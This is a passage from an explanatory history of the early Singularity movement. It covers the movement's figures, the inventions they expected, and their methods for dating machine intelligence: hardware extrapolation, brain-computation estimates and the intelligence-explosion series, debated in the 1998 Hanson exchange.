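# Technology Forecasts of the Early Singularity Movement: Expected Inventions, Dates and Weapons Risks

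## Who made the forecasts and what they meant by the Singularity

The early Singularity movement was a loose network of scientists, engineers, science-fiction writers and amateurs, most of them in the United States, who expected a handful of technologies to transform human life within a few decades. It was active from about 1983 to 2006. Members expected machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, computers more intelligent than any person, human minds running on computers, and people who had made themselves more intelligent with implants, drugs or altered genes. Many also expected the same inventions to lead to terrible weapons and accidents, and they argued at length about which invention should come first.

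Most of the forecasters used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which they thought prediction would fail. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to make the word famous, used it to mean a period of very fast technological change. The Singularity could therefore have happened under one definition but not the other.

### The people and institutions

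The oldest of the movement's central ideas comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote two decades before the movement began, while at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

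Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, supplied the word. He recalled in 2001 that he first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists that article as his first in print on the subject. He made the full statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived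 before 2005 or after 2030.

The movement took most of its expected inventions from books published between those two texts. K. Eric Drexler came to the movement from the campaign for space colonies. As a student at MIT he worked for Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who designed them, and in 1981 he published a first paper on what he then called molecular engineering. The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'* (2012), traces Drexler's interest partly to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman on building things at nearly atomic scale. In 1986 Drexler published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, and he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and prepared for it.

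Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, and it became the movement's standard reference on moving human minds into computers. Vinge listed Good's paper, *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children* among the sources for his 1993 essay. He disagreed with Drexler's view that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely, because he thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. Moravec probably read Vinge too, since a copy of the essay, titled *Technological Singularity*, is on a server of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute.

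The Extropians read all of them together. Max More, a philosophy student from England who had moved to Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, naming it after their word for the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997). *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists ten books that cover the basics of Extropian thought, including *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children*. Reboil's *Extropy* page, an index of the magazine, lists a review of *Mind Children* in the second issue by More, under his birth name O'Connor, and two later articles by Moravec.

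Kurzweil came from business. His inventions included a machine that reads print aloud, and he wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). McCray notes that enthusiasts had been discussing the Singularity for years before the 2005 book brought it wide attention. The last institution to appear was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer from the Extropians list, co-founded it in 2000, at first to speed up the development of superhuman AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

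Marvin Minsky, an older artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, appears almost everywhere in this history. He wrote the introduction to *Engines of Creation*, supervised Drexler's doctorate, sat on Foresight's board and mentored Kurzweil. He also gave the keynote at the Extropians' 1995 conference, and Vinge cited his *Society of Mind*. Forecasts from these people often agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they had the same books and in several cases the same teacher.

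### Size and money

No membership list covers the whole movement, but the available figures suggest that it had few members and many readers. *Engines of Creation* sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Reason's *Premature Prophets*. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's 1995 report for the British *Observer*, says the Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members in March 1995, with another 500 people following its mailing list, and had its office upstairs in More's apartment. A later blog post, Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, puts the list at only about 100 people, including Moravec, Drexler, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. McClellan's figure is the better one, since he was reporting at the time and could ask More.

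The Extropians had almost no money. One of the two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute told Roots of Progress that they began with none, and in 1995 More admitted that the institute was just scraping by. Basic membership in the United States cost $30 a year in 1997. At that rate, 360 members would bring in around $11,000, hardly enough to print a magazine. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* reported that the institute shut down after 17 years.

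Foresight did better because it had backers in Silicon Valley. Its early donors included Mitch Kapor of Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk, who saw a market for software to design molecular machines. A colleague who helped launch Foresight said the more usual donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand. Apple and Sun Microsystems sponsored its conferences, and by 1993 it could offer substantial prizes for research. According to McCray, the founders were veterans of the L5 Society, a space-colony club that never had more than about 5,000 members, and they deliberately avoided building another mass movement. They still had some reach into government. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of McCray's longer history, *The Visioneers*, recounts that Al Gore invited Drexler to speak at a congressional hearing in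 1992.

McCray's "visioneers" are people who combine a vision of a new society with detailed engineering studies, mostly outside the usual system of research grants. The term describes Drexler well but hardly fits Vinge. The group was also more politically mixed than the Extropians' libertarian reputation suggests. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) examines mainly American sources from the 1960s onward and finds three partly conflicting pictures of how a posthuman future would come about. One is based on the unlimited liberty of the individual, another on the market's ability to order knowledge, and a third on adding up individual interests over the very long term.

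### The technologies they expected

Molecular nanotechnology meant manufacturing by machines that place molecules precisely. Its central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that builds other structures, including copies of itself, under programmed control. Drexler's 1981 paper proposed that chemists would learn to design proteins, use them to make molecular-scale devices, and use those devices to make a second generation of machines that could build to complex atomic specifications. The Extropians expected desktop factories, near-perfect recycling, computers millions of times denser than those of the 1990s, and robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA. Their main argument that this was possible came from biology. Krieger and colleagues pointed out that some bacteria already copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Drexler presented his designs as "exploratory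 engineering", the study of things that present tools cannot make but physical law seems to allow.

A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and can redesign itself to become more intelligent. The attraction was that its builders would not have to write a humanlike mind, only a program good enough at programming to take over the job, and provide enough computing power to run it. Good (1962) had sketched something similar, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could be built for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. In his account, people could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor.

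Uploading meant copying a human mind from a brain into a computer. The Extropian version assumed that memory and personality lie in the connections between neurons, so a sufficiently exact model of the network would have the same personality as the original. This would require much faster computers and instruments that could map a brain in fine detail without destroying it. Krieger and colleagues expected nanotechnology to provide both. They preferred a variant in which tiny computers would replace neurons a few at a time, so that consciousness would continue without a break. An uploaded person would escape bodily death and think hundreds to thousands of times faster. McCray finds an early form of the idea in a 1929 book by the scientist J. D. Bernal.

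Intelligence amplification is the raising of human intelligence with computers, implants, drugs or genetic change. Vinge used the term in 1993 mainly for networks and interfaces. He thought it a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Some of his projects were modest, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, but the implants were more ambitious. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and that tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million, but only if surgeons knew the fine wiring of vision and could place an enormous number of electrodes precisely. He also proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he also listed bioscience under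 intelligence amplification.

Genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of human DNA, was the biological part of that programme. Its advocates hoped it would produce cleverer, healthier and longer-lived people. It required knowing which genes affect those traits, which nobody knew in any detail, and a safe way to change them in an embryo or an adult. Vinge included biological improvement of the human intellect among his four routes but gave it only a single line. The Extropians wrote more about "smart drugs", which people could already take.

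### Three meanings of the word

Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought that people had been mixing together under the word "Singularity". Good's school, the intelligence explosion, holds that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can improve the technology that made them, which can then produce still smarter minds. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a nuclear chain reaction. Someone could accept this claim about a mechanism and still believe that much about the outcome is predictable.

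Vinge used the word to mean a point beyond which people cannot predict what will happen. Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue would move, he argued, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level, so nobody of merely human intelligence can foresee a world run by superhuman minds. Vinge had met the problem as a novelist. In the 1983 article he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He said an author could set a realistic story more than a century ahead only by putting a nuclear war in between. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University has archived, he said he chose the word because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

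Vinge was not perfectly consistent about what defined the Singularity. In his 1993 essay he calls its essence "the superhumanity" in one passage and "the intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea, in another. He was firm that technological progress did not qualify without a greater-than-human mind. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in human history, which ever-faster technological progress seemed to be approaching. Vinge acknowledged the precedent but thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress.

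Kurzweil's meaning is closer to von Neumann's and is based on accelerating change, the idea that progress speeds up because technology builds on earlier technology. On this view, people who judge by the recent past underestimate what is coming. In its strong form, the idea is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. *The Singularity Is Near* describes the Singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

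The core claims of the three schools support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but their strong forms conflict. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts Vinge, who says nobody can predict that far ahead. The forecaster also contradicts Good, whose machines would not develop on a human timetable.

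The meanings had started to drift long before Kurzweil's book. Marc Stiegler's 1989 story *The Gentle Seduction* explained the Singularity as a time when technology would change too fast for people to keep up. That sounds more like acceleration than Vinge's meaning, although a character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if to two people. The story is on the Extropians' reading list, but their FAQ gives another definition, the moment when progress is fastest, just before physical limits begin to slow it. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no argument about why the moment would matter.

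By Vinge's definition, a world with working assemblers, desktop factories and medical robots that repair cells would not have reached the Singularity if nobody had made a mind more intelligent than a human being. He considered almost exactly this case and expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a golden age that might also be the end of progress. Kurzweil counted such inventions as part of the Singularity, since he imagined billions of microscopic robots enhancing human bodies and brains. He also expected superhuman machine intelligence, so he would not have called the process complete, but he could fairly have said that it was well under way.

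### From believer to activist

In 1991 Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote a column for *Extropy* and renamed himself Mark Plus in the Extropian fashion, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. Under this original definition, a person had to agree with Vinge but did not have to act on that belief.

Within the decade, "Singularitarian" had come to mean an activist who works to bring the Singularity about, or a "friend of the Singularity" in the Extropians' glossary. Yudkowsky set out a creed for such activists in *The Singularitarian Principles*, written in 2000, the year he co-founded the Singularity Institute. His Singularitarian believes that the Singularity is possible, natural rather than mystical, and good for the world, and therefore works towards it. Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity", would have met the 1991 definition of a Singularitarian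 but probably not this one. He thought the Singularity very likely, but wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away.

In 2005, Kurzweil defined a "singularitarian" as anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. This definition is stricter than Potts's but much looser than Yudkowsky's.

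## How dates for machine intelligence were calculated

Most of the movement's dates for machine intelligence rest on a short calculation about computer hardware. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, finds out how much current computers can do, and assumes that they will keep improving at the same rate. This gives the year when computers will be as powerful as a brain. Some forecasters added a second calculation, for what would happen once machines took over the research. It puts the Singularity soon after that year, in one version exactly three years later.

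### The hardware formula

Let B be the number of operations a second that a brain performs, C the number that a current computer performs, and d the time computers take to double in power. Computers have to double log₂(B/C) times to get from C to B, so:

date = present year + d × log₂(B/C)

Yudkowsky summarized this in six lines in November 1996, when he was 17, in an email to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine and, he thought, missed the more important technology. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and current computers at 10¹², with computer speed doubling every eighteen months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. The email gives "approximately 2025" for the Singularity. Yudkowsky did not show his working, but he expected the Singularity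 three years after computers matched human researchers, which accounts for the difference. A blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes a version from his website in which computers match the brain in 2021.

The date depends on the logarithm of B, so large errors in B change it relatively little. Multiplying B by ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about five years. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 10¹⁷, a thousandfold difference, Yudkowsky's date moves fifteen years, from 2021 to 2006. This helps explain why people were willing to publish dates when nobody knew B well.

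The doubling time affects the date more. With Yudkowsky's other numbers, doubling every twelve months gives 2013 and doubling every two years gives 2030. It was unclear which doubling time to use. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) complained that Moore's law was ambiguous. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in 1965 that chip density was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. By the late 1990s it was again doubling about once a year. Bostrom suggested applying the name to computing power per dollar, since this was the relevant measure for AI and engineers might increase it without shrinking transistors.

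Forecasters also did not know how long Moore's law would last. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, was the most confident that it would continue. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about 3 micrometres across, engineers had predicted an end to progress, though laboratories already had most of the solutions. He expected the similar worries of 1996 to prove unfounded too. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for about another fifteen years, until around 2012. Beyond that, he said, forecasters would have to consider what was physically possible, which would not tell them when anyone would build it. His own later hardware dates, 2015 to 2024, fall after that period.

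The choice of computer can move the forecast date by decades. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030, according to a passage that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Both dates use the same estimate of the brain's computing power, but the supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as the personal computer. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, which take twenty years at eighteen months each.

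### How much computing does a brain do?

The simpler of the two main ways to estimate B, the brain's computing power, was to count connections. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second per synapse at about 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil similarly multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶.

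Moravec preferred to start with a part of the brain whose job engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

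Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he had based on the retina. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess with the power of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. If his estimate had been ten times larger, one three-hundredth would have been just as plausible, so the agreement is weak evidence.

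Bostrom accepted the retina method as a lower bound and saw no reason to think the retina was less efficient than the rest of the brain. But he noted that 10¹⁴ operations a second allows only about 1,000 per neuron, too few to simulate each one properly. The estimate therefore works only for programs that copy what a cluster of a thousand neurons does without simulating the individual cells. Researchers might not learn to write such programs until they had already built a human-level AI using more computing power, so the lower figure might not apply to the first one.

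Other experts' estimates varied far more widely. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. A few thought that the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take fifty years, until 2042. In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom added a figure from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate part of the cortex in great biological detail. Simulating the whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Starting from the fastest computer of 2005, the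 formula gives a date of about 2030 for reaching that speed.

| Forecast | Brain, operations a second | Computer | When it matches the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 10¹⁷ | current computers, type not given | about 2021, from his inputs |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
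| Bostrom, 1998, low | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, high | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |

Bostrom calculated his ranges of dates using doubling times of twelve and eighteen months. Starting from the fastest machine of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, the formula gives 2014 and 2022 for his high estimate of the brain's computing power, slightly earlier than the dates he printed. Moravec raised his own estimate of the brain's power tenfold between 1988 and 1998 but still expected cheap hardware to match it before 2030. The increase required 3.3 more doublings, but by 1998 he believed that computer power was doubling every twelve months, which more than made up for them.

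### From hardware to a thinking machine

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and the forecasters allowed for this in very different ways. Moravec noted that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target and that their successors would pass it in about a decade. But he argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He therefore based his forecast on when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000, and expected good programs to follow once researchers could afford the computers.

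Bostrom estimated the software separately. He allowed up to ten years for supercomputer power to reach AI researchers, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He thought this knowledge might be enough because the cortex seems to be mostly general-purpose. Experimenters had rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part learned to respond to visual features. If most of the brain's structure comes from learning, programmers would have to copy only a few learning rules and a starting layout. Bostrom concluded that there was a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he added that he had meant only that there was a case for it, and that he put the probability of it happening by 2033 below 50%.

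In his 1993 essay, Vinge relied on the steady trend in hardware rather than a calculation of this kind, and said that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for making such claims for the past thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated forever, so Vinge responded to Platt's criticism by giving calendar years, 2005 to 2030. This window is close to the workshop's majority view, which works out at 2002 to 2032, though he did not say he took it from there. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would probably need hardware much more powerful than the brain before they became self-aware.

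He thought the forecast could fail altogether if neurons were as powerful as the workshop's pessimists believed. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design and there would be no AI to take over the work. The formula does not account for this, because its doubling time is fixed whatever happens in AI.

Kurzweil gave the most precise dates. He expected hardware as powerful as a human brain to cost $1,000 in about 2020, then allowed most of another decade for scientists to work out how the brain operates and for programmers to copy it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he has repeatedly named 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a human can. He calculated his date for the Singularity, 2045, differently in *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second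 by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy 10³⁵ calculations a second. He estimated the combined power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations a second, so the computers bought in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as humanity.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He chose that threshold himself, and a threshold of a million would have put the date ten doublings earlier. Vinge's date instead marks the first mind more intelligent than a person. Kurzweil's nearest equivalent is 2029, which falls within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

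The oldest date comes from Good, who thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He gave no calculation for it that anyone could check.

### Does hardware predict AI?

Yudkowsky later sharply criticized the method he had used at 17. Much of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary argument with Moravec in 1988. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Yudkowsky says that AGI's arrival date depends on at least three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth in computing power, but they can hardly measure the growth of knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the computing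 power required.

On this view, B is not a threshold, because the computing power needed depends on how much researchers know. They may need far more than a brain uses if they know little, and far less if they know a great deal. Yudkowsky was confident about the second case. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must run huge numbers of them in parallel. A fast chip can imitate many slow parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow neurons, however many there are, cannot in general imitate a long chain of fast steps. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should therefore take a computer very little.

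This objection is serious because it removes the method's main attraction, its tolerance of large errors. A thousandfold error in B shifts the predicted date by only fifteen years, but if the missing knowledge changes the requirement by a factor of ten billion, the date shifts by fifty years.

In a defence written long before, Moravec claimed that AI had improved at the same pace as the computers its researchers used, and that this also explained the field's bad record. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, because shrinking budgets and a growing number of research groups pushed researchers from multimillion-dollar machines to desktop ones. When that power began to double every year after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the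 country.

He matched abilities to computing power. A computer with 1 MIPS could track a white line, one with 10 could follow complex grey patches, as a cruise missile does, and one with 100 could follow a road. By his conversion, a self-driving van with 100 MIPS had about the mental power of a housefly. Chess programs supported his case because they had run on better machines than other AI programs. Computer makers had been lending chess programmers their best machines since about 1960 for the publicity, and chess programs reached world-champion level while the rest of AI was still far behind.

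In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, pointed out that the computing power going into AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human effort by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress, partly because more hardware lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas. She doubted that any reasonable amount of computing power would let an old chatbot program compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

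Christiano estimated that a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the computing that the winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By these estimates, hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could not make good use of very large amounts of computing.

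Shulman and Kosoy can both be right if better hardware makes better methods worth looking for. Then the formula gives the date when a certain kind of research becomes affordable, and machine intelligence arrives some unknown time later. Christiano thought Moravec had meant little more than this in 1988. He read the 2010 figure as a statement about computers, and Moravec's real forecast as something like 2010 to 2030 with wide error bars. Bostrom's 2005 postscript supports the weaker reading. IBM's Blue Gene/L had by then reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, and Bostrom had seen no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, though Moravec could fairly answer that AI researchers did not have a Blue Gene to work with.

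### The feedback series

Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In his 1962 version of the argument, he expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage. That version gave no timetable, but Yudkowsky's email did.

The reasoning goes like this. Computers double in power every eighteen months because the people who design them need eighteen months of work for each doubling. Now suppose that machines which think at human speed take over. They need eighteen months for the first doubling. They then move to the new computers, think twice as fast, and finish the next eighteen months' worth of work in nine. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and so on:

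18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first. A first doubling of 18 months gives a total of three years. The version on Yudkowsky's website starts with a doubling of two years, so its total is four.

No real computer can become infinitely powerful, so at least one assumption must fail before the three years are up. Yudkowsky knew this, and in the same email he called his arguments "totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because bacteria in a dish also double on a regular schedule, yet they don't outweigh the world after four days. He also thought them too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

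The three-year total depends on every doubling of computer speed needing the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead needs r times as much thought as the last, the doublings take 18, 18 × (r/2), 18 × (r/2)² months, and so on. When r is 1.5, the total is six years. When r is 2, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and computer speed keeps doubling every eighteen months forever. When r is above 2, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

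The series also leaves out the time needed to build the factory and test the chips, which faster thinking may not shorten. If such work takes six of the eighteen months, every doubling takes at least six months, and infinitely many doublings can no longer fit into a finite time. Any fixed delay, however small, has the same effect. Bostrom mentioned that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that a new chip took about 400 engineers, which suggests that the fixed part is large in practice.

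In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers worked on much older or much newer computers. He guessed that it would hardly change, with a doubling taking perhaps seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. The series assumes that machines replace the engineers instead of assisting them, so his guess does not refute it. But it means that decades of faster computers without faster progress are poor evidence either way, and that progress need not speed up much until machines take over the part of the work that people find slow.

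Bostrom's version of the feedback argument needed fewer assumptions. He said that even if nobody improved the software of the first human-level AI, running it eighteen months later on a computer twice as fast would double its thinking speed. A few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a human-like mind at much higher speed. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another, which people cannot do with each other, and investors would put in more money as the machines became more useful. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would follow fairly soon, but his argument did not involve infinite speed or a three-year deadline.

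### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to get these claims examined properly. He announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and that 13 had replied. Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate on the Extropians' email list followed in September. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, Moravec, Minsky and Drexler among those invited, but none of the four replied.

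Hanson's own objection was that efforts to become more intelligent have diminishing returns, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but their productivity does not grow without limit, because schools teach the most valuable things first. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. In terms of the series, Hanson was saying that r is larger than one and may well be about two.

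Hanson also asked what "progress" meant. On the email list, he paraphrased Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with processor speed, and tested this against economic growth. Growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had barely changed during the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster. He argued that a faster mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but need not raise the rate of growth afterwards.

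Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that there might be a threshold. He said that computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, so nobody should expect to see their effect yet, but that on current trends they would do most of the thinking within a few decades. Hanson was willing to suppose this, but said the economy might then double about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

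More, the founder of the Extropians, expected machines of human-level intelligence and agreed that people could speed them up. But he argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to make themselves smarter with it. He predicted a "Surge" instead of a Singularity, with the step to superhuman intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, doubted that speed would produce intelligence. He argued that if people can now model the mind of a small insect, a computer a million times as powerful will let them run many such minds very fast, but won't make those minds more intelligent.

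Vinge partly agreed about software. He proposed, half seriously, a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If that were true, exponential progress in chips would bring only slow, steady progress in what computers can do, and large projects would keep collapsing under their own complexity. That September, he ranked a very sudden Singularity first among the possible outcomes. He ranked second the possibility that no Singularity would happen because people would fail to manage complexity.

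Progress in chess does look rather like Murphy's Counterpoint. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found a nearly straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. It argued against Good that if exponential inputs produce only linear gains, a machine that improves itself need not cause an intelligence explosion. But the result depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64% of the time, whether the players are beginners or champions, and a lead of 1,000 points puts the odds at more than 300 to 1. Computers went from hopeless to unbeatable while their ratings rose in a straight line, and nobody knows the right scale for measuring intelligence in general.

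Hanson ended the exchange disappointed, because he had assumed that Vinge had a theory specific enough to argue about. He decided that Vinge's concept came down to big changes once superhuman minds exist, and that Vinge held his strong opinions about timing separately and would not defend them in detail. Yudkowsky, the most enthusiastic of the 13, was no more helpful about dates. He said that the final stage might take a fraction of a second, and gave the same guess as Vinge for when it would happen, 2005 to 2030.

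### When machines do only part of the research

The feedback series starts only when machines do all the research. If they take it over gradually, the early gains are small. Suppose machines did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go a third faster, and an eighteen-month doubling would take thirteen and a half months. The next doubling would also take thirteen and a half months unless the machines' share kept rising.

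By the same arithmetic, an early speed-up is a poor predictor of later ones. If machines do half the work instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, which is likely to consist of the tasks that are hardest to automate or the ones More had in mind, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

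In Yudkowsky's series, machines design faster computers, and each doubling of speed arrives as new hardware. Machines could instead improve AI software. A better training method can be used as soon as someone has tested it, without a new factory, so the fixed part of each cycle may be much smaller than it is for chips. But a better method does not necessarily make the machines think twice as fast, and unless it does, there is no reason to expect the cycle to shrink from eighteen months to nine.

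## How dates for molecular nanotechnology were reached

Forecasters dated molecular nanotechnology by judging which tools researchers would need, which would come first, and how long each might take. They could not calculate a date from a rate of progress because they had no target comparable to the brain's computing power, and nobody could measure how far chemists were from building an assembler.

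*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and his co-authors, says that physics can show how molecular machines would behave but not when anyone will build them, and that timetables "can only be guessed at".

### The path from cells to assemblers

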